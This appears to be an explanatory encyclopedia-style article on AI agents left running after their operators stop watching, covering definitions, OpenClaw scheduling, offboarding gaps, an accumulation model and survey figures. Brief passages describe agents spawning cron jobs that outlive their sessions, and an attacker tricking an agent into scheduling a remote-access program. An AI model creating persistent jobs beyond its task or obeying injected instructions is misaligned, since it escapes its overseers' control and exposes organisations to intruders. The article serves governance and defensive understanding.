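# Abandoned and orphaned AI agents: what happens when operators stop watching

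## What is an abandoned or orphaned AI agent?

An abandoned or orphaned AI agent is an AI system that can still act after the people in charge of it have stopped paying attention. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools, memory and credentials that let it take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. Companies and individuals use agents to answer email, update customer records and run code. Many agents start work on a timer, which keeps running even if the owner changes jobs, finishes the project or goes on holiday.

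In *AI makes mistakes, too*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes an agent he left running unattended. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project on a Mac Mini that he reaches remotely. The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly. Albergotti spent two weeks in Europe with a poor data connection and did not check on it. He had set no limit on how often his account could buy another $5 of credit, and on some days OpenAI charged him more than 20 times. He came home to a bill of just under $500 and had no idea why. The computer and the account were both his, and he could have stopped the agent on any day he checked.

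### Agent, operator, trigger, credential

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in which researchers tried to break live agents, defines an agent as a system that runs on a language model and can plan and take actions towards a goal over repeated steps. Microsoft's documentation for its Microsoft 365 admin center counts any AI-powered entity that performs "tasks or interactions" with some autonomy, which includes assistants that do little more than answer questions from a set of documents. The difference matters for neglect because an assistant that only responds to people does very little once they stop using it.

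The operator, or owner, is the person or organisation that set the agent up and has the authority to change or stop it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the owner from the provider, the company that supplies the underlying model. Albergotti was the operator in his case, and OpenAI was the provider. A provider can cut an agent off from its model, for instance when a subscription lapses, but the operator decides what the agent is for and what it may access.

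A trigger is whatever starts an agent's next run. It may be a schedule (a "cron job", after the Unix program that runs commands at set times), a periodic check-in (a "heartbeat"), or a message from another system (sent to a "webhook", a web address that other software can call when something happens). An agent that works in short runs stays active only because triggers keep starting it. Albergotti's agent needed no trigger because it was a single run that did not end.

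A standing credential is a key, token or account that keeps working until somebody revokes it. Unattended agents depend on these because nobody is there to log in for them. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that the firm Arrakis Security analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' systems and found that 19% used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations. Deleting an agent does not necessarily remove its credentials, and its access can last for months after its name disappears from the company's inventory. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) points out that an agent may share a token with two other automations, so nobody can tell which permissions to withdraw, and that it may already have scheduled a job for the following week.

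### How an agent keeps acting with nobody present

A language model produces output only when something sends it input, so an agent that stays active for months depends on the ordinary software around the model. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people use to run personal agents on their own machines, documents that software in detail. Its central program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, not inside the model, and saves its jobs to a file, so a restart does not lose them.

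OpenClaw had two mechanisms for starting a run without a person. The heartbeat, as OpenClaw documented it in spring 2026, worked like this:

1. Every 30 minutes, by default, the Gateway sends the model a fixed prompt. The prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and not repeat old tasks from earlier chats.
2. The Gateway also supplies the files that hold the agent's instructions and its long-term memory. The model therefore has the context to continue earlier work.
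3. The model replies. The reply may call for an action, such as answering an email or running a script, and the Gateway carries it out with whatever access the owner has set up.
4. If nothing on the checklist needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which the Gateway discards. The owner sees nothing.
5. The Gateway waits for the next half-hour.

No step requires the owner. According to the documentation, the agent skips a heartbeat if the checklist is empty, no task is due, the agent is busy, or the time falls outside the active hours the owner has chosen. The documentation does not list the owner's absence as a reason, and by default no active hours are set, so the check-ins run day and night. Discarding the acknowledgement is sensible, since few people want 48 all-is-well messages a day, but it also makes a healthy agent and a forgotten one look identical from the owner's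 chat window. In that version, even an alert stayed inside OpenClaw unless the owner had picked a channel for it.

Cron jobs are the other mechanism. Each has its own task and schedule, such as a briefing at seven every morning, and can run in a separate session that sends its result to a chosen channel. A one-off job deletes itself after it succeeds. A recurring job keeps running until someone disables or removes it, or a fault stops it. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, the same scheduler also accepts webhooks and incoming Gmail messages as triggers.

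OpenClaw has since removed the separate heartbeat and converts existing ones to ordinary scheduled jobs, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. Setup still creates one job by default, called "Proactive check". It runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets another interval, and it reports to the owner by direct message. The change also removed a small safeguard. A heartbeat with nowhere to deliver its message used to skip its run, but a converted one runs anyway.

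An agent that wakes twice an hour wakes 48 times a day, or 17,520 times a year. In spring 2026, the default for owners who connected through an Anthropic login was once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. Each wake-up is a full call to the model. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat that carries the whole conversation history uses around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for), so 48 of them use 4.8 million tokens a day. The same check uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens if it starts a fresh session each time.

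These figures are maximums. *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, a blogger's account of an OpenClaw agent that its owner left without instructions for 23 days in early 2026, records 723 heartbeats in that period, or about 31 a day. That is fewer than a half-hour timer would give, although the owner had at some point shortened the interval to ten minutes. An agent also does not necessarily act when it wakes. Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal unprompted, and that cron jobs often failed to run until a software upgrade on 10 February 2026.

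The blogger's agent also shows that the timer can keep running when the model is unavailable. The subscription to the model lapsed around 5 March, but the timer kept firing every ten minutes, and each call returned an error. The owner checked on the agent on 7 March and shut the software down.

### Watching, stepping in and answering for it

When people say that "nobody is looking after" an agent, they may mean that nobody is watching it, that nobody could stop it, or that nobody is responsible for it. In practice, one of these can be true without the others, and most of the confusion about neglected agents comes from treating them as the same thing.

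A person is watching an agent if they see what it does often enough to notice trouble. Watching is a matter of degree. The blogger still glanced at automatic summaries that the agent posted to Discord, a chat service, which confirmed little more than that it was running.

Somebody can step in if they have both the access and the authority to change the agent or switch it off. The blogger had both throughout, and ended the experiment with one command. People do not lose this ability just because they don't use it, but they can lose it for other reasons, such as a lost password.

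A person is responsible for an agent if they have to answer for it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for giving agents identities in a company's directory, separates this responsibility from technical administration. An "owner" is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, while a "sponsor" answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, but an owner is optional. Sponsors cannot change an agent's configuration, but they can disable it.

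A name in the sponsor field is weak evidence that anybody is watching the agent. According to Semperis, a company that sells directory security, an agent whose sponsor's or owner's account has been disabled still appears to have somebody assigned, does not show up on the overview page, and is easy for administrators to miss.

A stricter view makes all three conditions part of control itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, with consequences for them if they fail. It separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A neglected agent is typically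 subject to technical control but not institutional control, so by this definition nobody controls it, even if someone could turn it off with one click. Whether that is enough to call it "rogue" is disputed, and the answer depends largely on which of the three conditions a definition puts first.

### Forgotten, orphaned, abandoned and dormant agents

A neglected agent is one that can still act but that nobody is watching, although its operator or a successor exists and could step in. The term covers three kinds of neglect, which differ in what happened to the operator.

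| Term | What happened to the operator | Who could step in | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten agent | No longer remembers or knows that it is on | The operator, once reminded | The operator |
| Orphaned agent | The responsible person left or changed jobs, and the organisation remains | The organisation's administrators | No named person until the organisation appoints one |
| Abandoned agent | Knows that it is on and has given up attending to it | The operator | The operator |

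Albergotti's looping agent counted as forgotten while he was away, because he knew he had Codex but did not know it was still working.

*Zombie Agents* (Gooch, 2026) gives a typical example of an orphaned agent. A contractor on a six-month job sets up an agent to handle a workflow, then leaves, and the agent stays on. The company can still shut it down. Microsoft's admin center treats this as routine maintenance, with a card that counts agents without owners and a button for assigning a new owner. Some trade usage is looser. *Orphaned Agent*, an entry in NHI Management Group's glossary of "non-human identities" (accounts that belong to software), covers any AI or software identity that keeps its access without a clear human owner, whether or not a particular person left.

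The blogger's agent comes close to being abandoned. Its owner knew it was on and had decided to stop intervening, but he still glanced at the summaries. It was clearly abandoned only in the last two days, when the timer was still firing and he was not looking. A simpler example would be a hobbyist who sets an agent to post on a forum, gets tired of it, and leaves it running because turning it off is a chore.

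A dormant agent is enabled and still has its access but has not run for some time. An example is a sales assistant that nobody has called since spring but whose key still opens the customer database. The term describes the agent's activity, so it can overlap with any of the other terms. Arrakis Security measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, with cut-offs at 60 and 180 days. Under the 60-day cut-off, an agent that prepares a report once a quarter would look dormant for roughly the last month of every quarter, even though it is working as its owner intended.

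Several of these labels can apply to one agent. If nobody remembers the contractor's agent, it is both orphaned and forgotten, and if its trigger never fires, it is also dormant.

An agent is neglected when somebody could still step in but nobody is paying attention. In other cases, nobody could step in even if they were watching, because the owner has died and nobody else has the logins, the only key to the server is lost, or the agent runs on machines where no single party can switch it off. A neglected agent can end up in this state, for instance when the last employee with the password leaves. If a company closes but a buyer or liquidator holds the accounts, its agent is still only neglected.

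An agent that works alone overnight is not neglected if somebody reads its log in the morning. An agent that breaks its instructions under an attentive owner is not neglected either, because the failure is in its behaviour rather than in anybody's attention.

### The words "orphan" and "zombie"

Both words are borrowed from Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux. In Unix, a running program is called a process, and the process that started it is its parent. An orphan process is one that keeps running after its parent has ended. Engineers sometimes create orphans on purpose so that a long job can continue after the user logs out.

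Orphaned agents resemble orphaned Unix processes up to a point. When a Unix process's parent exits, the system immediately assigns it a new one, traditionally a process called init. An agent whose owner resigns gets no automatic replacement unless the company has built a way to assign one. Engineers have also long dealt with orphans on remote machines by giving each process a fixed amount of time and ending it unless it requests more. An expiry date on an agent or its credentials applies the same idea, except that a person does the renewing.

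A zombie process is nearly the opposite of an orphan. It has finished running, and only its entry in the system's process table remains until the parent process collects its final status. The kill command has no effect on it.

Security writers use "zombie agent" in two ways. Gooch, who works for Saviynt, a company that sells identity management, applies it to agents that outlive their project or owner but keep valid credentials and continue to operate. In Unix terms, those are orphans. Other writers use it for an agent that an attacker has taken over, by analogy with "zombie computer", a machine controlled by an attacker. The two conditions call for different responses, so it is clearer to call them "neglected" and "hijacked" than to use "zombie" for both. A neglected agent is still following its owner's last instructions, and the organisation needs to find someone to take charge of it or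 retire it. If an agent has been hijacked, it is following someone else's instructions and the organisation has an intruder to deal with.

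## How do agents come to be left running, and why do they pile up?

Almost every neglected agent was started by someone who wanted it, and it kept running after that person left or its purpose ended because nothing triggered a shutdown. The cases in security reports, vendors' documentation and users' descriptions mostly follow six routes. Only the first, in which an employee leaves, normally alerts anybody, because human resources processes the resignation and the IT department gets a list of accounts to close. Nobody makes such a list when a project loses its budget or a hobbyist gets bored.

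### The builder leaves

When IT closes a former employee's accounts, it ends everything that person did by logging in, but not necessarily what they set up to run without them.

Whether an agent keeps running depends largely on whose credentials it uses. OpenAI's workspace agents, which staff can build inside ChatGPT and share with colleagues, can use either an "end-user account", where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, or an "agent-owned account", where the agent uses one shared connection and nobody has to sign in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* advises builders to use a service account (one that belongs to software, not to a person) for the shared connection, and to avoid personal accounts unless they understand the risks. An agent that works in the background often has to use the shared setting. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security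 overview* explains that agents in Slack generally rely on shared or builder-configured connections because Slack cannot pause a run while somebody signs in.

The advice is sound, since an agent connected through a personal account can expose that person's data to everyone who uses the agent. But following it also means that closing the builder's account doesn't stop the agent. Automations that do depend on a personal account may stop working while the company still needs them. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a guide to the office automation tool Power Automate, warns that flows can fail if they use connections tied to the departed owner's account.

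Security specialists call the wider problem "improper offboarding". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks it first among the risks of non-human identities. OWASP's contributors rewrote the entry in April 2025, in a change titled *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), so that it covers three cases:

- A company retires an application, and the accounts and keys that the application used stay active ("stale" or "dormant").
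- The owner of an account leaves, and the account stays active without a new owner ("orphaned").
- An administrator or developer who has seen an account's credentials leaves, and nobody revokes them ("partially offboarded employee").

The last case can affect an agent even if its owner is paying full attention, because the person who left knew the key but never owned the agent.

The entry rates improper offboarding as widespread, easy to exploit and hard to detect. Those ratings cover every kind of machine account, so they are only weak evidence about agents in particular. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also points out that the exploitability score assumes the weakness is already present and the attacker has the necessary skills. The score therefore measures how easy the attack is once a company has made the mistake, not how often companies make it.

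One of OWASP's examples shows why a handover may not be enough. A developer builds an application that the business depends on, then leaves. The company properly transfers ownership to a new team, but nobody on that team fully understands the application or realises that it relies on an access key. The key stays active and unnoticed, even though everything has an owner on paper.

Software platforms handle a person's departure in different ways, and few switch anything off. When an administrator removes someone from a ChatGPT workspace, that person's projects and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) pass to a workspace owner, but their conversations and files do not, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. The new owner therefore receives the GPT without the discussions that might explain it. In Microsoft 365, a shared agent can become ownerless when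 the company deletes its creator's account, and it then stays on Microsoft's list of ownerless agents until an administrator blocks, deletes or reassigns it. In reply to *Agent when user is deleted?* (DKTOA, 2025), a question on Microsoft's community forum, one user said that agents made in the full version of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, also stay in place, and that colleagues who had access keep it. Microsoft (2026) lists orphaned agents among the ten main Copilot Studio risks, citing outdated logic and unmanaged access.

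### The builder changes teams

When an employee moves from sales to finance, her account stays valid. Somebody should ask which agents she was running in sales, but it is easy to imagine that in most companies nobody does.

Microsoft is inconsistent about whether this creates an orphan. According to its instructions for reassigning Copilot Studio agents, an agent becomes orphaned when its owner leaves the organization "or changes roles". But the ownerless count in the Microsoft 365 admin center updates when the company permanently deletes a user. By that measure, the woman in finance still counts as the owner of an agent she stopped thinking about in March.

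Microsoft's identity governance product can handle a sponsor's departure through "lifecycle workflows", automated steps that run when an employee joins, moves or leaves. Microsoft lists three that concern agents: an email to the manager about the change of sponsor, an email to any co-sponsors, and a transfer of sponsorship to the manager. If the company doesn't set these up, according to Microsoft's implementation guidance, a departing sponsor's agents "silently transfer" to the manager and keep whatever permissions they had. Simform, a software company that compared the relevant documentation, concludes instead that sponsorship transfers only through a workflow task. So without the workflows, an agent's sponsor is either a manager who may not know about it, if Microsoft is right, or somebody who has left, if Simform is.

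Even after finding an inherited agent, a new team might leave it alone for a long time. Two points in *Agents that outlive their creators*, a blog post about Copilot Studio, help explain why. The post argues that an agent contains its builder's judgement calls, such as what counts as sensitive and which cases to escalate, and that builders rarely write down their reasons. It also argues that a conventional automation usually throws an error when it fails, whereas an agent may return a plausible wrong answer. The post offers no data for either point, but both fit how language models behave.

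### The project is cancelled

Cancelling a project is a decision about money and people's time. The team moves to other work and everybody keeps their job, so human resources has nothing to process. The agent should stop when the project does, but the team that would switch it off no longer exists.

*Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026, TechRadar) reports that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This figure doesn't measure how many agents were left running, since many of those projects presumably ended before anyone had built a working agent.

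Better evidence comes from a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) reports that 52% of organisations had a defined process for creating agents or bringing them into service, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring them. Only 19% expressed high confidence that agents are fully retired once nobody needs them. Simko works for Token Security, which commissioned the survey and sells tools for managing agents. The respondents were also judging their own organisations, and their low confidence does not show how many agents were left running. But the gap between 52% and 21% is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered both questions.

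Companies had this problem with machine accounts before they had agents. Glozshtein (2024), in *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities*, describes how companies sign up for a service to do one job, such as moving data from an old system to a new one, and forget about it once the job is done. She is a product director at Oasis Security, which sells software for cleaning up such accounts. Her customers' two most common complaints were that they could not tell which accounts were unused, and that they did not know what an account was for and were afraid of breaking something.

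An operator may also shut an agent down but leave part of it behind. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and the permissions attached to it. If the operator only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an owner and a business purpose before an agent gets any credentials. Someone who finds the agent later could then check whether that purpose still exists. The paper favours short-lived access, but its list of registration fields includes a creation time and no end date.

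### The company closes

When a company fails, everybody who knew about its agents may leave within a week. A liquidator may take over the accounts, but the job is to sell assets and pay creditors, so the liquidator is unlikely to notice a scheduled agent with no resale value. Most such agents probably stop when the hosting company or the model provider stops getting paid. An agent on a free plan or a prepaid annual contract could run longer, and in that time the company's web domain could lapse and someone else could register it.

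Evidence on this route is thin. The closest treatment is a work of fiction, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), written as a draft technical standard dated 2035 for agents that live on a blockchain. In its premise, such an agent keeps running when its owner dies, loses the secret phrase that unlocks the wallet, or is an online collective that has "quietly dissolved into apathy". The story is speculative, but its premise matters now because an ordinary company's agent eventually stops if nobody pays its bills, while an agent that pays from its own wallet can keep running until the money runs out.

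Of these cases, only the apathetic collective is clearly one of neglect, and only while its members still hold votes they could use.

### A personal user loses interest

Agents can be left running because their users lose interest gradually. Somebody sets up an agent in January to track flight prices or sort email, uses it for a few weeks, and by spring has stopped reading its messages. No single event prompts the user to shut it down. The monthly payment might, if the user had to approve it each time, but subscriptions renew by default.

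How a person pays affects how long an agent can be left running. Albergotti was paying for usage, and his agent's loop showed up as a bill of almost $500. A flat subscription gives no such signal, because the charge is the same whether the agent works all day or not at all, and a familiar $20 charge is easy to overlook on a card statement. Ending payment doesn't always shut everything down, either. The blogger whose agent ran for 23 days let his model subscription lapse, but the timer on his machine kept running.

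*Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that removing an agent works very differently for companies and for consumers. A company can, at least in principle, offboard an agent as it would an employee. A consumer who forgets about an agent has no IT department to remove it.

### An agent schedules a job of its own

An agent can also leave other processes running. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a user asks for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. The agent creates a cron job and confirms it, and the session ends. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the connection. The job still runs every week, using a key that stopped working in April, and tries to post to a Slack channel that somebody archived in May.

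The user asked for a reminder, not a cron job. He did not choose the job's name and may not know it exists. The job should have ended with the connection, but the people who retired the connection had no reason to look for a reminder in someone else's account. The failures are also easy to miss because the error messages go to a log that nobody owns.

According to the blog, prompting users about clean-up would not be enough to fix the problem. People who ask for something weekly expect to go on wanting it, so if the agent asked when to stop, they would tell it to leave the job running. They also never had to learn how the scheduling system works, so they don't know where to look for the job later. Developers judge agents by the tasks they complete and give no credit for deleting old jobs. The blog offers no measurements for any of this, but the first point at least is easy to recognise.

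The technical trail from an action back to the agent that caused it can also break. An operating system records which program started which, so a security tool can often trace a suspicious action back to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes how this fails for scheduled jobs. The agent writes the job to a file and exits. An hour later, the system's cron service reads the file and starts the job, so the trail leads back to cron, and only the file links the job to the original request. The paper's example is an attack in which somebody tricks an agent into scheduling a program that gives the attacker remote access, but a harmless reminder is hard to trace for the same reason.

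Agents can start other agents and scheduled jobs, and some create background jobs with no end condition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents an organisation believes it has decommissioned may persist, use its resources and take actions for which it remains answerable. The paper presents this as a risk to plan for, not an observed event. As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose assigning a named person to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. That would cover an instruction to approve refunds but would probably miss a Tuesday reminder, because people wouldn't consider it consequential.

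### Starting is easy, and stopping is somebody else's job

All six routes depend on how easy it is to start an agent without deciding when it will stop. Creating a workspace agent in ChatGPT takes a few minutes. The builder describes the agent in a sentence or two, reviews a draft plan and clicks to create it. Adding a schedule means choosing a channel and a frequency, and the steps in OpenAI's guide do not include an end date. OpenAI launched the feature switched off for companies on the Enterprise plan, but turning it on is one decision for the whole company, not a check on each agent.

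Stopping an agent takes more work than creating one. Somebody has to remember that it exists, work out whether anybody still relies on it, find its keys and accept the blame if something breaks. Deleting an agent in ChatGPT is permanent, which gives a cautious person another reason to wait. There is also no central point for retiring agents. Help Net Security notes that HR can offboard people because every hire went through HR, whereas anyone with the right tool can create an agent.

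Owners also have little incentive to remove agents. A dormant agent costs its owner almost nothing. A busy one may charge a budget that nobody reviews, and if it leaks data or sends wrong answers, customers and colleagues are likely to suffer first. Deleting an agent brings little thanks and, if it was still useful, a lot of complaints. Leaving it alone is reasonable for each individual, so the total grows. Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis Security, told Help Net Security that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". He sells a product that addresses this, but his account matches Glozshtein's from two years earlier.

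### A worked example of accumulation

A simple model shows how a modest rate of neglect can lead to many neglected agents over time. The model's figures are hypothetical.

Suppose staff create 100 new agents a month. Each month, owners deliberately retire 5% of the agents they are attending to, and another 5% become neglected by one of the six routes. The number of attended agents grows until it levels off at 1,000, where the 10% lost each month equals the 100 created. At that point, owners retire 50 agents a month and another 50 become neglected.

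Now suppose that somebody finds and removes 2% of the neglected agents each month. At first this removes very few, so the number of neglected agents rises by nearly 50 a month. It keeps rising until it reaches 2,500, when 2% is 50 and removals equal arrivals. If a rule instead stops each neglected agent two months after its owner last attended to it, the number settles at 100, because 50 arrive each month and each stays for two months.

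The table starts with 1,000 attended agents and no neglected ones.

| Time elapsed | Neglected agents if 2% are removed each month | Neglected agents if each stops after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 540 | 100 |
| 2 years | 960 | 100 |
| 3 years | 1,290 | 100 |
| 5 years | 1,760 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2,280 | 100 |
| Eventual level | 2,500 | 100 |

At 2% removal, neglected agents outnumber attended ones after a little over two years. This takes longer at a company that starts with no agents, because it needs time to build up its attended agents. After three years, it would have about 1,000 neglected agents instead of 1,290.

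The number of neglected agents eventually levels off at the number that become neglected each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays neglected. If 2% of neglected agents are removed each month, the average stay is 50 months, so 50 newly neglected agents a month lead to a total of 2,500. With C new agents a month, a retirement rate r, a neglect rate n and a removal rate d, the total is C × n/(n + r) ÷ d.

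The formula shows why removal matters more than neglect in the long run. The share of agents that end up neglected, n/(n + r), can never exceed 1. In the example it is one half, so even if every agent were eventually neglected, the stock would only double, to 5,000. The average stay has no upper limit, so if nobody ever removed any agents, the stock would grow by 50 a month forever.

Halving the neglect rate to 2.5% a month lowers the eventual number of neglected agents by only a third, to about 1,670, because more agents stay attended for longer and some of those are neglected later. To get down to 100 without changing the removal rate, the company would have to cut neglect to about 0.1% a month, a fiftieth of its starting value, which would require people to almost never forget an agent.

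### How far the example holds

The conclusion about removal applies to the long run, and companies have not been using agents for long. If the attended stock has already settled in each case, halving the neglect rate leaves fewer neglected agents than doubling the removal rate to 4% for roughly the first four and a half years. After that, doubling removal leaves fewer. The two-month limit shortens the average stay from 50 months to two, so it leaves fewer neglected agents than halving neglect by the fourth month. The limit would also apply to agents that people are using. If their owners had to renew every two months, the 1,000 attended agents would require 500 renewals a month.

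The 2% removal rate is a guess, and the available evidence bounds it only loosely. Data on leaked keys suggest a lower rate. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) checked whether keys and passwords that had leaked into public code on GitHub still worked. Of those detected in 2025, 77% did, compared with 70% for 2024, 66% for 2023 and 64% for 2022. These are different keys from different years, but if they aged in the same way, owners disabled almost a quarter of them fairly soon and then disabled the rest at only about 0.5% a month. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, attributes the delay to fear of outages. At 0.5%, the stock in the example would eventually approach 10,000, but after three years it would be about 1,650, not far above the 1,290 in the table.

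The Arrakis figures suggest faster removal. Of the enabled agents the company examined, 76% had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180. If agents fall idle at a steady pace, 58 of every 100 that reach two months of idleness are still idle and enabled at six months, so about 13% leave this group each month. That is best read as a ceiling on removal, because some agents leave by running again, and long-idle agents will also be scarce if the total number of agents is growing. At 13% a month, the example's stock would be just under 400. Some of the idle agents will also have attentive owners, so they are not neglected.

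The GitGuardian pattern also undermines the assumption that every neglected agent has the same chance of removal each month. Owners seem to either fix a problem early or leave it for years. If the same is true of agents, the stock would include a group that hardly shrinks, and assuming a steady 2% would make the company's cleanup look better than it is. A yearly audit would break the assumption in the other direction. If it found every neglected agent, the stock would climb to about 540, fall to zero and start again.

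Assuming a constant 100 new agents a month is another simplification. If creation instead grew by 5% a month, or about 80% a year, the number of agents would keep growing, but the neglected share would level off at around 42%, compared with 71% when creation is constant. A fast-growing company looks healthier than it is, because most of its agents are too new for anybody to have forgotten them. When growth slows, the neglected share rises towards 71% even though nobody has become more careless.

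Finally, the model's total doesn't reflect what the agents do. A neglected agent whose key has expired adds one to the total, and so does one that can still write to the customer database. Some of the 2,500 would be failing every week like the Tuesday reminder, and many might never run again.

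## How many neglected agents are there?

Nobody appears to have published a count of neglected agents. Security firms and software companies have counted groups that are easier to identify, such as agents that have not run recently, agents unknown to the IT department, and personal agents that anyone can reach over the internet. These counts can include agents whose owners watch them closely and leave out agents that are neglected.

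### Agents that have not run

Arrakis Security's 2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report has the fullest figures. Arrakis collected data from its customers' production environments over 12 weeks and found that 76% of enabled agents had been idle for 60 days and 44% for 180 days.

Arrakis also looked at how each agent starts, and Help Net Security reports that 22.9% of the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, one that accepts requests the agent cannot verify. Some let anybody who knew the web address run the agent. Others accepted requests from addresses they should have refused, or accepted the same request twice. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start if somebody outside the company sent an unsigned webhook, a message with no proof of who sent it. So out of every 100 enabled agents, about 76 were dormant, and an outsider could have started about 19 of those. Dormant agents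 were roughly as exposed as agents in general, which makes sense if nobody changes a trigger after an agent falls out of use.

Some of the other figures are less useful. Arrakis found that 70% of agents had a connection it classed as sensitive, a category that includes marketing platforms, and that 99.4% of those agents had no verified protection against data leaks on that connection. A test that nearly every agent fails cannot distinguish careless companies from careful ones, and some agents may have protection that Arrakis could not verify.

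Agents that run only once a quarter can't explain much of the 76% dormancy figure. Even if every agent in the sample ran quarterly, on staggered dates, only about 34% (31 days in every 91) would look dormant on any given day, and none would reach 180 days. Yearly agents could produce the numbers, since a sample made up entirely of them would show about 84% dormant and 51% dormant for at least 180 days, but it is hard to believe that most of these agents run once a year. Agents that wait for rare events are a better explanation. One that drafts notices after a data breach might sit idle for two years and still be doing its job.

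Many idle agents may never have been used. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" in the company's customers' systems had not been used since their creation, though their access was still active. These are assistants, such as custom GPTs, that users have connected to company data or services. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, explains that organisations treat agents more like quick experiments than like accounts that need managing. His explanation is plausible, but the company's percentages are hard to assess because it publishes them without a sample size. These chatbots act only when a user prompts them, so the risk from an unused one is that somebody could misuse its stored access.

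The Arrakis figures give only an upper limit on the share of agents that are neglected but still working. About 24% of the enabled agents had run in the previous 60 days, and somebody was presumably watching many of those. The neglected ones could make up 2% or 20% of the sample, and a record of last runs can't narrow it down.

### Agents that the company did not know about

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced its survey of 418 professionals, which also asked about retiring agents, under the headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments. The alliance ran the survey online in January 2026, and Token Security, which sponsored it, helped write the questionnaire.

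The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff "did not previously know about". The headline claims more than the survey answers support. A company that found one stray script counts the same as one that found a thousand agents, and "workflow" could include ordinary automation that uses no language model. The answers also cover only agents that companies had already found, so they don't show how many remain unknown, although 41% of respondents had made such discoveries more than once.

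In the same survey, 68% reported high visibility into their agents, so at least half of all respondents must have both claimed high visibility and found an agent they had not known about. The alliance reads this as misplaced confidence, which is probably right for some respondents. But companies that search harder for stray agents will find more of them, so the 82% partly reflects how hard companies searched.

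The bigger problem for counting neglected agents is that an agent unknown to IT may have an attentive owner. An assistant that a marketing manager builds without telling anyone and uses every morning adds to the 82%, while a departed contractor's agent that IT approved and listed two years ago does not. The finding that about one organisation in five has a formal process for retiring agents is more relevant to neglect, but it describes procedures and can't be converted into a number of agents.

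Respondents also answered questions about monitoring, which is closer to "watching". According to Simko, 16% monitored their agents continuously and 59% did so periodically. If respondents could pick only one answer, about a quarter of organisations did neither. Periodic checks can be enough for an agent that sends a weekly summary but too infrequent for one that issues refunds.

The closest thing to a total comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells API management software. It announced that large firms in the US and UK had deployed 3 million agents, that 47% of them were "not actively monitored and not secured", and that about 1.5 million were therefore at risk of "going rogue". The 3 million is the average number of agents at the surveyed firms, 36.9, multiplied by the roughly 85,000 businesses in the two countries with at least 250 employees.

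That method is reasonable for a rough total, although a few firms with very many agents can pull up an average. The share without monitoring is less certain. Gravitee's announcement gives 47%, while Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* reports that the same December 2025 survey of 750 IT executives and practitioners put it at more than half. The average in the findings was 53%. Since 47 and 53 add up to 100, someone may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. The wording also varies, from "not monitored and not secured" to "not monitored or secured". A closely monitored agent with a weak password would count under the second wording but not the first.

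A follow-up in June 2026 measured something different and produced a larger number. Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, reports 7,239,650 agents, of which 2,445,553 were "fully autonomous". Gravitee defines these as agents that can decide and act without approval. An attentive owner can still monitor such an agent, so the figure does not estimate how many agents run unsupervised, despite the headline. The seven-digit precision is also misleading. The total is presumably another extrapolation, because the 750 respondents would otherwise have had to report nearly 10,000 agents per firm.

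### Agents without an owner

Platform owners are better placed than survey firms to count orphaned agents, because their systems record who owns each agent. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a list of ownerless agents that a company can use to count its own. A company can also use a ready-made query, described in *AI Agents*, that finds agents whose owners' accounts are disabled or gone.

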